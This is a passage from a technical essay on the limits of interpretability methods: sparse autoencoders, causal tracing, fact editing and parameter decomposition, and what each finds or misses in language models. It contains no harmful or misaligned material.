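Average loss is also very insensitive to rare structure. Suppose a model's average loss is 2 and one mechanism is used once in a million tokens. Removing it raises the loss by 10 on each token that needs it, enough to reduce the probability of a near-certain word to about 1 in 22,000. The average loss rises by only 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001. An increase of 2.9% is 0.058, so the model could lose 5,800 such mechanisms before exceeding that limit.

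Goodfire's rule ranks activations separately on each token, so it keeps a neuron that is active on only one token in a million if the activation there is strong. But it can delete structure that is both rare and weakly active, particularly if that structure depends on many small activations that only matter together, and the average loss will barely change. A small rise in loss therefore shows that weak activations contribute little on typical text, though it is almost no evidence of whether they matter on unusual text.

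Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that an SAE that captures only half or even a tenth of a model's features might raise the model's loss by just a small fraction of a unit. Bushnaq also argued that an increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than an equal increase from 4.5 to 5.0. A better scale is how much smaller a model would have to be to do equally badly. If loss falls as a power of model size, with the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured for the Pythia models, a 2.9% increase in loss is equivalent to making the model about 29% smaller. The exponent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may differ, but the increase is probably more serious than it looks.

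A test on a specific task avoids this dilution. Faithfulness on subject-verb agreement compares scores only on sentences where agreement matters, so it would work just as well if such sentences were extremely rare. However, the researcher has to know which task to test, and this is often hard to know for rare structure.

The choice of text affects descriptions too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that Goodfire's conclusions depend on the documents and prompts behind them, and that a good explanation should predict behaviour in situations that nobody has seen. The post proposes testing several kinds of text:

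- new patterns that the model must learn within the prompt
- random strings of words
- tokens that are known to cause strange behaviour
- system prompts and other documents that training specially emphasised
- attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

The objection includes no example of a description that fails on such text, but the tornado mode shows how one could fail. A label may fit nearly all ordinary activations and still be wrong in the kind of document that ordinary samples leave out.

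Shabalin and Piotrowski tested one type of rare structure directly, using 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. Each phrase is rare, although phrases of this kind are common. For each phrase, they selected the neuron that best distinguished it from other text. These neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the context that activated each neuron most almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the top context contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases.

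The high score is misleading because a phrase is rare compared with the rest of the text. A score of 0.988 means that the neuron is more active on the phrase than on a random other token 98.8% of the time. If the phrase occurs ten times in a million tokens, about 12,000 other tokens activate the neuron more strongly than a typical occurrence does. For example, a neuron that responds to "York" could separate "New York" from most text without representing the phrase.

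More neurons seem to help. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons than an ordinary model that uses similar compute, the context that most strongly activated the best neuron for a phrase contained that phrase in 20.1% of cases. For the other phrases, the result shows only that the best single neuron's strongest context does not reveal the phrase. Several neurons could still represent it together, and its activations could be too weak to appear at the top of any one neuron's range.

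## What sparse autoencoders find and what they miss

A structure that no single neuron picks out may still have a direction in activation space, to which many neurons each contribute a little. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for such directions without labels. The set of directions an SAE learns, called its dictionary, can reveal structure that single neurons do not, such as many of the two-word phrases in Shabalin and Piotrowski's test. It is less clear whether the directions in a dictionary are the ones the network uses, and what the dictionary leaves out.

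### How an SAE works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes one number for each latent from an activation vector. It takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries using that latent's weights, adds a constant, and applies a sparsity rule that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its latent's direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the squared difference between this sum and the original vector. The latents' directions form the dictionary, which often has 16 to 64 times as many entries as the vector has dimensions.

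The main versions differ in their sparsity rule:

- The earliest SAEs apply a ReLU and add a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the latents' values.
- TopK SAEs keep the *k* largest values for each vector and set the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest values across a whole batch of vectors, so *k* is only an average.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent.

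Matryoshka SAEs also require the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the vector on its own, which pushes general concepts towards the front.

Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the encoder projects each input onto all three. The vector (3, 2.9) gives readings of 3, 2.9 and 4.17. A TopK SAE with *k* = 1 keeps only the largest reading and rebuilds the vector as (2.95, 2.95), which is almost right. The result is the same whether the network stored one feature or two.

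A transcoder has the same parts, but it receives the input of an MLP layer and tries to reproduce the layer's output.

### Why frequent and large features come first

Anthropic published a dictionary for a one-layer language model in 2023 and dictionaries with millions of latents for its Claude 3 Sonnet model in 2024. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), the Claude 3 Sonnet study found that whether an SAE learned a particular chemical element, city, animal or food depended predictably on how often it occurred.

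This follows from the loss. Suppose a feature has its own direction, takes the value *a* on a fraction *p* of inputs, and is otherwise zero. Without a latent for it, the squared error is *a*² each time the feature appears. With a latent of value *f*, the loss is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, where λ*f* is the sparsity penalty. If *a* is above λ/2, the loss is smallest at *f* = *a* − λ/2, and the latent lowers it by (*a* − λ/2)² per appearance, or *p*(*a* − λ/2)² on average over all inputs. If *a* is below λ/2, the best value of *f* is zero and the latent doesn't lower the loss, however common the feature is.

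The first section compared a rare character (value 10 on one input in a million) with a capital letter (0.02 on half of inputs), which had the same variance. With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.1, adding a latent for the character lowers the loss by about 0.000099, while adding one for the capital letter doesn't lower it at all. Rare features therefore compete for a limited number of latents, and very weak ones may not get a latent even in an unlimited dictionary. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but a weak feature still gets a value only on inputs where it is among the *k* largest.

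In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) found this effect of size in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". One vector inside an attention head encodes both names, but the recipient's name contributes slightly more to it than the giver's. Across a wide range of settings, SAEs had a reasonably accurate latent for up to 85% of the recipients' names and for at most 10% of the givers'. Subtracting part of the recipient's contribution from the activations increased the number of latents for givers.

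The same pattern appeared with artificial features that differed only in size when the standard for a match was strict. It disappeared under looser standards, so the weaker features did have latents that represented them, though inaccurately.

### Recovery of known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations. They stored 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. (The cosine is the inner product of two directions after scaling both to length 1.)

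When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE recovered three of the 3,200. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, so the activations contained enough information to identify the feature directions. The other three therefore failed because of their methods, and their failure is not evidence against superposition.

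In a second test, the features' frequencies ranged from one input in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. An SAE can miss most features and still explain most of the variance because, at these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the rarest 57% for less than 2%.

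Real features are also correlated and nested, and the benchmark *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes both properties. It stores 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are children of others, as "golden retriever" is of "dog", and appear only when the parent does. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, since an SAE trained on a real language model presumably has fewer latents than the model has features. The benchmark scores each latent as a detector of its closest feature using F1, which is high only if the latent is active on most inputs with the feature and on few without it.

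Matryoshka SAEs did best, reaching about 0.88. Linear probes trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features reached 0.97. Labels made the probes' task easier, but their success shows that the features could be recovered. Every feature in the benchmark is a direction by construction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the shortfall to the SAEs.

Matryoshka SAEs also reconstructed the activations poorly. SAEs that select their latents one at a time, each to fit the error left by the previous ones, reconstructed them best. When the benchmark's features were packed into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well, apparently because they were fitting the interference. The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error may therefore not be the one that best matches the true features.

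### What random controls reveal about the usual scores

For language models, researchers have to rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these scores would fall if an SAE could not learn properly. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Google's small Gemma-2-2B model and restricted some of them in one of three ways. The first version had fixed random decoder directions, and the second had fixed random encoder weights. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

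| BatchTopK SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score measures how well the single best latent detects a concept such as the language of a text, where guessing gives 0.5. Fixed random directions lower this score only slightly, probably because with 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any broad concept by chance.

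The editing score averages success at changing one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and success at leaving other facts, such as the language people speak there, unchanged. An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 0.5, not far below the frozen decoder's 0.56. In a later layer of the same model, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51.

The soft-frozen SAE comes closest to the trained one, including on descriptions. A judge model using short descriptions of its latents predicted their activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the trained SAE. But each latent could still learn a good deal, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The result shows that the scores do not require accurate directions, but it does not show that random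 directions would be enough. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the activations, and had a language model describe the latents. For the larger models, these descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained network. Descriptions scored near chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that the input had no consistent structure.

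A random network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on which word it received. A latent that is active on one particular word is easy to describe whether or not the network was trained. Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens each latent responded to and found that latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained network, but not of the randomised ones. A good description score thus shows that a latent follows some regularity in the text, but showing that the network learned that regularity requires further evidence.

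In a more demanding comparison, Makelov and colleagues built a reference dictionary from labels, such as which name is the recipient, and tested whether SAE latents could control the model as well as this dictionary did. Latents from some SAEs trained on the task's own sentences could. In a task about years, swapping as few as two latents in each of several attention heads gave the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without a swap. One latent captured a real regularity that few people would have thought to list. It responded to recipients whose names start with "E", and on ordinary web text it was active just before words starting with "E".

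The results were weaker for SAEs trained on general text. In a small story-writing model, changing up to eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of the labelled directions.

### Latents that stay silent

A latent can have the right direction and still be inactive when its feature is present, because the encoder determines when the latent is active and the decoder contains its direction. Bal (2026) tested the two separately in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. Bal trained a toy autoencoder that stored 22 features in eight dimensions, then trained a TopK SAE with 128 latents on its activations. Every feature had a matching latent with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Two of the 22 matched latents had absolute cosine similarities above 0.999 but were never active on 500 inputs containing their feature.

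In both cases, the toy network had stored two features in opposite directions. The same latent was the closest match for both, but a latent's value normally can't be negative, so it was active for the first feature and inactive for the second. Manually setting it to a negative value still raised the second feature's output with little effect on the others. The latent's direction could therefore be used to steer the second feature, even though its activation couldn't be used to monitor that feature.

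The match looked perfect only because the measure ignored the sign. Bal concludes that the SAE learned one latent for each pair, but the matching rule kept only the closest latent in either direction. It could have missed another latent with the correct sign and a slightly lower absolute cosine.

Bal's headline figure of up to 77% silent latents comes from a deliberately degraded SAE, in which 17 of the 22 matched pairs had a silent latent. Those 22 include pairs below the 0.90 bar. In a repeat run of that SAE, 18 pairs passed the bar, and three of their latents were silent. A test on GPT-2 Small was too small to give a rate. Only seven of 83 concepts had a latent with a cosine of even 0.5, and one of those seven latents was silent.

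Absorption has the same symptom but a different cause. It arises when one feature implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog". Suppose the network stores "dog" along (1, 0) and "poodle" along (0, 1). Poodles then give the activation (1, 1), and other dogs give (1, 0). Two different dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly.

| Dictionary | Values for other dogs | Values for poodles | Sum for poodles |
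|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (1, 0), poodle (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Dog (1, 0), poodle (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary uses one latent for a poodle instead of two, and the sum of its latent values is smaller, so it is better under either kind of sparsity rule. An ordinary encoder can implement it. If *x* and *y* are the two entries of the activation, the dog latent computes ReLU(*x* − *y*) and the poodle latent computes ReLU(1.41*y*). The poodle latent has absorbed the dog feature, and the dog latent is active for every dog except poodles.

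The name "dog" is now wrong for this latent, because the latent is inactive on dogs that other latents in the dictionary cover. If latents for particular breeds covered 60% of all mentions of dogs, a monitor that relied on the dog latent would miss those mentions, which are the ones the dictionary represents in most detail. The dog latent would still pass most checks, because its direction is exactly right, it is never active without a dog, and its strongest examples all contain dogs.

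David Chanin and colleagues named absorption in 2024 and found it in SAEs for real language models. According to Bal, changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not remove it. The example shows that absorption does not require superposition, since the network's two features have perpendicular directions in two dimensions. The absorbing dictionary wrongly suggests superposition, because its own two directions have a cosine of 0.71. Absorption is therefore evidence against relying on sparsity to identify the network's features.

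### Splitting and unstable dictionaries

The latents an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. Engels and colleagues describe two kinds of latents that larger SAEs add. Some represent features that smaller SAEs lack entirely. Others result from splitting, where several more specific latents replace one that the smaller SAE already had. For example, one latent for dogs might become several for different breeds. The training objective doesn't determine the size at which splitting should stop, so we can't infer how many features the network has from the number of latents.

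SAEs do not always split features in meaningful ways. In the sentences about Mary and John, the recipient's name comes either first or second. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs split this distinction into ten or more latents, each active on a small, mostly separate set of sentences with no clear meaning in common. SAEs trained with different random seeds or sentences made similar splits more often than chance would predict, so the splits were not just accidents of training.

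They then showed that such a dictionary can score better on the objective even with unlimited data. Their artificial activations form two clusters in 100 dimensions, with centres at opposite points two units from the origin and random noise of variance 1 in every dimension. A dictionary with one latent for each cluster captures all the structure in the data. But a random dictionary of 1,000 latents, with directions drawn from a scaled copy of the data, had a lower total loss at every penalty strength they tested.

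This happens because the clusters make up little of what an SAE has to reconstruct. The average squared length of an activation is 104, with 2² = 4 from the cluster centres and 100 from noise. Two latents along the line between the clusters can account for at most the 4 from the centres and 1 from the noise along that line, which leaves 99. A thousand latents can each fit some of the noise in the other dimensions, and the SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained with many latents on this data did use many of them. A lot of dense variation in the activations can therefore make an SAE miss a simple structure that is present.

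Retraining an SAE from a different random start changes the dictionary too. Some of the difference comes from stopping training too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Bright Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer for modular arithmetic. Their reconstruction loss settled within about 20 passes through the data, but agreement between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It levelled off at an average cosine similarity of 0.73 between each direction and its closest counterpart, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries. Liu observed the same delay in Pythia models.

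Longer training would thus remove only some of the disagreement between seeds. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues doesn't guarantee agreement here, because it applies only to dictionaries that reproduce the activations exactly. Disagreement between seeds doesn't show that the network lacks definite features, since most SAEs in the artificial tests above missed features that were definite.

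### The unexplained remainder

Even a well-trained SAE does not reconstruct the activations fully. The trained SAE in the table of random controls, for example, leaves 15% of the variance unexplained. This remainder, called dark matter in the literature, could contain features the SAE has not learned yet, errors the SAE itself introduces, or structure that is not a sum of a few directions.

Engels and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by predicting the remainder from the original activation with a linear function. The prediction should succeed if the dictionary merely lacks a feature with its own direction. For example, if an unlearned feature contributes 2 × (0, 0, 1) to an activation and nothing else uses the third dimension, a linear function that copies the third entry predicts the missing part exactly.

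The squared length of the remainder could be predicted with an *R*² between 0.70 and 0.95, so it is fairly easy to tell which tokens an SAE will rebuild badly. Larger SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Predicting what an SAE misses means predicting the remainder's direction as well as its length, and the *R*² for the full vector was between 0.15 and 0.72.

They next compared SAEs of different widths that used about 60 latents per token. In the middle layers, the linearly predictable part of the remainder shrank as the dictionary grew, as expected if larger dictionaries learn more of the missing features. The other part stayed roughly constant. The total remainder fitted a power law plus a positive constant. If the trend continues, even an extremely wide SAE with the same sparsity would leave a remainder.

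The constant part shrank when SAEs used more latents per token, so the condition about sparsity matters. If a typical token had 100 active features, an SAE limited to 60 latents could miss some of them at any width, even if every feature had a direction. The positive constant is therefore stronger evidence against describing these activations with about 60 latents than against the idea that they are sums of feature directions.

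The two parts of the remainder seem to differ modestly. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, it left 59% of the variance unexplained in the unpredictable part and 54% in the predictable part. Its latents for the unpredictable part were also about five percentage points harder to describe. Both parts mattered to the model, since restoring either one to the rebuilt activations reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

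Some of the remainder could come from the encoder. As with the three-colour code, a simple encoder can wrongly decompose a mixture that a search for the smallest total recovers. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studies this gap between an encoder's output and the best sparse code. To measure how much the gap matters, Engels and colleagues kept the learned dictionaries and replaced the encoder with a step-by-step search. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and hardly changed the part that could not be predicted linearly, so better encoders would not remove most of the remainder.

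In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposes that the remainder encodes how features combine, such as what "surprise" means next to "birthday" rather than "diagnosis". Adding a component that predicts the remainder from the SAE's latents and their pairwise products reduced the error by about 23%. However, 95.5% of the correction came from the part without products, which only computes new weighted sums of the latents. A better ordinary dictionary might achieve much of that, so the experiment is limited evidence that combinations explain what SAEs miss.

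These figures are shares of activation variance, which is a poor measure of how much of a particular answer a dictionary explains, because a small part of the variance can determine the next word. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, uses transcoders to follow influence from a model's input to its output. Researchers can then measure path weight, the share of that influence that passes only through latents and not through the remainder. This share can fall quickly as paths get longer. If a tenth of the influence goes through the remainder at each step, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence along five-step paths avoids it.

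A third measure is the share of prompts for which a researcher judges the resulting explanation satisfactory. This share depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the dictionary, so it can't be compared with a percentage of variance or path weight.

### Circles and curves

Unlike the failures described so far, some structure in language models conflicts with the assumption that every feature has a single direction that a better SAE would find. Engels and colleagues found circular representations in Mistral and Llama, including a two-dimensional one in which the days of the week lie in order around the circle, with Sunday next to Monday.

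An SAE can reconstruct this circle accurately without representing it as a circle. If the days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart, the component along Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the other days. A latent that subtracts 0.62, applies a ReLU and rescales the result is active only on Tuesday. Seven such latents, one for each day, reconstruct all the days perfectly, with one active at a time.

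Two coordinates, one horizontal and one vertical, would also be enough. Since latents cannot be negative, an SAE would need four of them, for right, left, up and down. Most days would then activate two latents, and their activations would sum to as much as 1.41 instead of 1. The sparsity rule therefore favours one latent for each of the seven days over latents for the circle's coordinates.

"Tuesday" is an accurate name for one of these latents, but a list of seven such names leaves out the order of the days, and therefore that two days after Saturday is Monday. A network can calculate such facts by rotating around the circle, as the modular-addition network does with its waves. This calculation depends on how the latents' directions are arranged, not on any one latent.

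Anthropic researchers described a similar case in a model that counts the characters in a line of text to decide where the line should end. The model represents the count as a position on a curve through several dimensions. Several latents each respond to one range of counts, and together they cover the curve.

A continuous curve can be divided among any number of latents, and no particular number is the natural one. Suppose an angle can take any value on a circle and an SAE uses one latent at a time. Ten evenly spaced latents leave about 3.2% of the variance unexplained, and twenty leave about 0.8%. A larger dictionary can keep reducing its error without finding any new feature, and each split will look like a more precise concept.

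SAEs depend on the assumption that each feature has one direction, and circles and curves are evidence against it. They are compatible with superposition in the broader sense, since the planes that contain two circles can overlap just as two directions can. An SAE trained on such activations still contains some trace of the circle or curve, because latents for neighbouring stretches tend to have similar directions. Labelling each latent separately discards this similarity, so finding the whole shape requires examining the directions together.

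## Structure read from the weights

Every SAE learns from the activations that some sample of inputs produced. If the network doesn't use a regularity on any text in the sample, the regularity's direction never appears in those activations and the SAE can't learn it. The weights stay the same on every input, so they also determine what the network would do with texts that nobody has tried. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(*x* + *y* − 10) outputs zero whenever *x* and *y* are both below 5. It looks dead on a sample of such inputs, but we can calculate from its weights that the input (6, 6) would give it an activation of 2.

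The neuron's weights do not show whether any text ever produces (6, 6), because that depends on all the earlier layers. The same matrix can also serve thousands of regularities, and nothing in its entries marks where one ends and another begins.

### How much a network stores per parameter

Researchers can measure the total information in a network's weights without dividing the weights into parts. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on biographies of invented people. They picked each detail at random from a known list, so they could count the information in bits. A birth month, for example, carries log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. A network can therefore store less information about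 facts that rarely appear in training, even when it has the capacity to store more.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separated memorised content from general knowledge. A model may predict a sentence well because it was trained on that sentence or because the sentence is predictable. To tell these cases apart, they compared the trained model with a reference model that captures the general patterns of the text. If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻¹⁰, the trained model has memorised 30 bits of it.

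Random strings have no general patterns, so anything a model learns about them is memorised. When GPT-style models were trained on such strings, their memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however many strings they saw. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold about 5,100 strings of 64 symbols drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. This figure is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's, but the two studies used different data and defined storage differently.

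When trained on real text, the models memorised more until the training data exceeded their capacity. They then memorised less of each text and began to generalise. This is consistent with general rules acting as compression, since one rule takes fewer bits than the many examples it covers. But a network can also generalise when it has room to memorise. The modular-addition network lost its memorised table even though the table held only about 3,800 answers of 6.8 bits each, or 26,000 bits, far less than a network of its size can hold.

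These figures are averages over whole networks, calculated from their outputs, so they don't imply that any particular weight holds two or three bits of a particular fact. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where individual facts are stored in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

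1. The first run is normal, and the experimenters save all the internal vectors.
2. In the second, they add noise to the words "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved vector, at one word and one layer.

If restoring a vector makes the model predict "Seattle" again, that vector carries information used to produce the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the best single vector recovered 8.7 of them. The strongest early effects came from the middle layers at the last word of the subject, mostly through the MLP layers.

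They then edited facts there by treating the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory. The activations of the layer's neurons at the subject's last word form a key *k*, and the matrix *W* turns the key into a value *Wk*. To replace this value with a new one, *v*, the simplest edit is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*·*k*).

The edit makes *W*′*k* = *v* exactly, but it also changes the output for any other key *k*′ by (*v* − *Wk*) × (*k*·*k*′)/(*k*·*k*). If two keys of equal length have an overlap of 0.1, the output for the second key changes by a tenth as much as the output for the first. Meng and colleagues reduced this leakage by accounting for which keys are common in ordinary text. Their edits usually worked, and many readers took this as evidence that causal tracing had found where the facts were stored.

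Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* It implies that edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the largest effect for the fact in question. Edit success was almost unrelated to the size of that effect. The choice of layer predicted most of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for the fact hardly improved the prediction. Other editing methods gave much the same result.

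This is less surprising given the architecture. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit can make a layer add "Rome" even if that layer never supplied "Seattle". A successful edit shows that a location can control an answer, but the original fact may be stored elsewhere. Restoring a vector doesn't locate the fact either, because the vector contains everything the earlier layers added.

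Later work found that the edits were narrower than they looked. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether an edit also changed the facts that follow from it. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Rome should also place it in Italy. The editing methods often failed these tests, and stating the new fact in the prompt did better. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made many edits in a row. The models gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then failed abruptly. Leakage between overlapping keys would produce at least the gradual decline.

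These results fit Shone and Dunlap's finding that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons. If a fact is spread over many places, editing one can override the usual answer without removing the rest of the fact.

### Splitting the weights into components

Causal tracing requires a researcher to choose a fact first, but parameter decomposition tries to split the weights into mechanisms without a target chosen in advance. Apollo Research (2025) described a component as a vector in parameter space, which is a list with one number for every weight in the network. The mechanism a network uses to recall that the sky is blue, for example, could be a single component spread over many neurons and several layers.

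The components should add up to the original weights, and few of them should be necessary on any one input. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by

*W* = [2 0; 1 3],

where the semicolon separates the rows. This matrix is the sum of [2 0; 1 0] and [0 0; 0 3]. The first part reads the first entry of the input and writes along (2, 1), while the second reads the second entry and writes along (0, 3). On the input (1, 0), the second part contributes nothing, so we can remove it without changing the output. On (1, 1), both are necessary.

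Many other pairs of matrices add up to *W*, and we choose among them by requiring that few components be used. This requirement alone can select the wrong ones. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional vector, but the inputs in the data point in only three directions, red, green and blue, at 120 degrees to one another. Copying takes two components, one for each dimension. We could instead use a component for each colour that reads and writes only along that colour's direction, plus a remainder that makes the total correct. On pure red, the red component alone gives exactly the right output, so this decomposition needs one component instead of two. But it is a lookup table, with no component for the copying.

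We can fix this by requiring the output to stay the same no matter which unneeded components are kept. If, on a red input, we also keep the green and blue components but leave out the remainder, the output becomes 1.5 times too large. The invented components therefore fail the test, while the two real ones pass.

Researchers have developed three versions of the method so far.

**Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD)** split a network's weights into components that each covered the whole network. For each input, it used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed, ran the network with only the top few, and trained the components so that the output still matched. It recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including features in superposition and a representation spread over several layers, but it needed heavy tuning and sometimes mixed mechanisms together. One of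 its tests was the compressed-computation network whose advantage Bhagat and colleagues later traced to mixed inputs, so APD's success there is weaker evidence about superposition than it first seemed. APD also needs far too much memory for large networks, since splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 components would mean storing 280 billion numbers.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method of the same name, **SPD**, which splits each matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads along one direction and writes along another, as in the example above. In a 768-by-768 matrix, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers to specify, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. A second network predicts how important each subcomponent is on each token, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1,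 and penalises any change in the output. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore stays unchanged, while one with importance 0 may be scaled down by any amount or removed. A separate penalty keeps the importances low.

**Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD)** also searches for the worst multipliers within the permitted ranges, so it can find damaging combinations that random sampling would almost never hit. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also added a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use. Two subcomponents that are each important on 1% of tokens therefore incur a smaller total penalty than a merged one that is important on 2%. This discourages the method from merging unrelated mechanisms that happen to write along the same direction, which it could otherwise do because their sum still has rank one.

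All three versions assume that mechanisms add up to the weights. This is trivially true if each neuron serves only one mechanism, because each weight then belongs to one mechanism. It is less clear whether this holds when mechanisms share neurons.

### What the method found in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 stayed alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. A typical token used 205 of them. The number alive hardly changed when they allowed for anywhere from half to four times as many subcomponents. Transcoder latents, by contrast, kept splitting as the dictionaries grew.

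The model has fewer live subcomponents than neurons, of which there are 12,288, even though the subcomponents also cover the attention layers. The difference is much larger in the second layer, where the attention matrices have 386 live subcomponents and the MLP has about 460, compared with 3,072 MLP neurons. Linsefors's argument against superposition in MLP neurons relies partly on counts like these.

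The count has two weaknesses as an estimate of how many mechanisms the model has. A mechanism that is essential on one token in two million has an average importance of at most 0.0000005, so its subcomponent would count as dead. The subcomponents also do not fully reproduce the model:

| Weights used | Loss | Share of original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
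| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the subcomponents that the method rates as important, the model therefore performs about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. This description may leave out much of what the model learned later, which probably includes a lot of rare structure.

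The results are more convincing for structure that is distributed but common. Attention layers have several heads, each of which takes information from particular earlier tokens. Researchers usually study these heads one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues found one pair of second-layer subcomponents that makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Both subcomponents are important on more than 96% of tokens. Removing their interaction sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. This mechanism has a simple description in terms of the pair, but a label for one head would describe only part of it.

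Other subcomponents were harder to name. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The subcomponent with the largest direct effect on this prediction gets its information from "princess", partly through a second subcomponent that is active on female names and words about women. This second subcomponent is also active in various other contexts, perhaps mostly scientific ones, so it appears to be polysemantic.

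The same sentence shows that a small circuit can be misleading. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that alone predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. The six form two paths, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other detecting that "lost" often comes before a pronoun. But when an adversary chose how much of the other subcomponents to include, the probability fell below 0.0005. When the search for a circuit included such an adversary, the resulting circuit needed 150 subcomponents, and a further attack still lowered its probability to 0.443. The six subcomponents make "her" more likely, but they don't suppress the parts of the network that make other words more likely. Many circuit studies remove everything outside the circuit at once, so they may also underestimate how many parts are involved.

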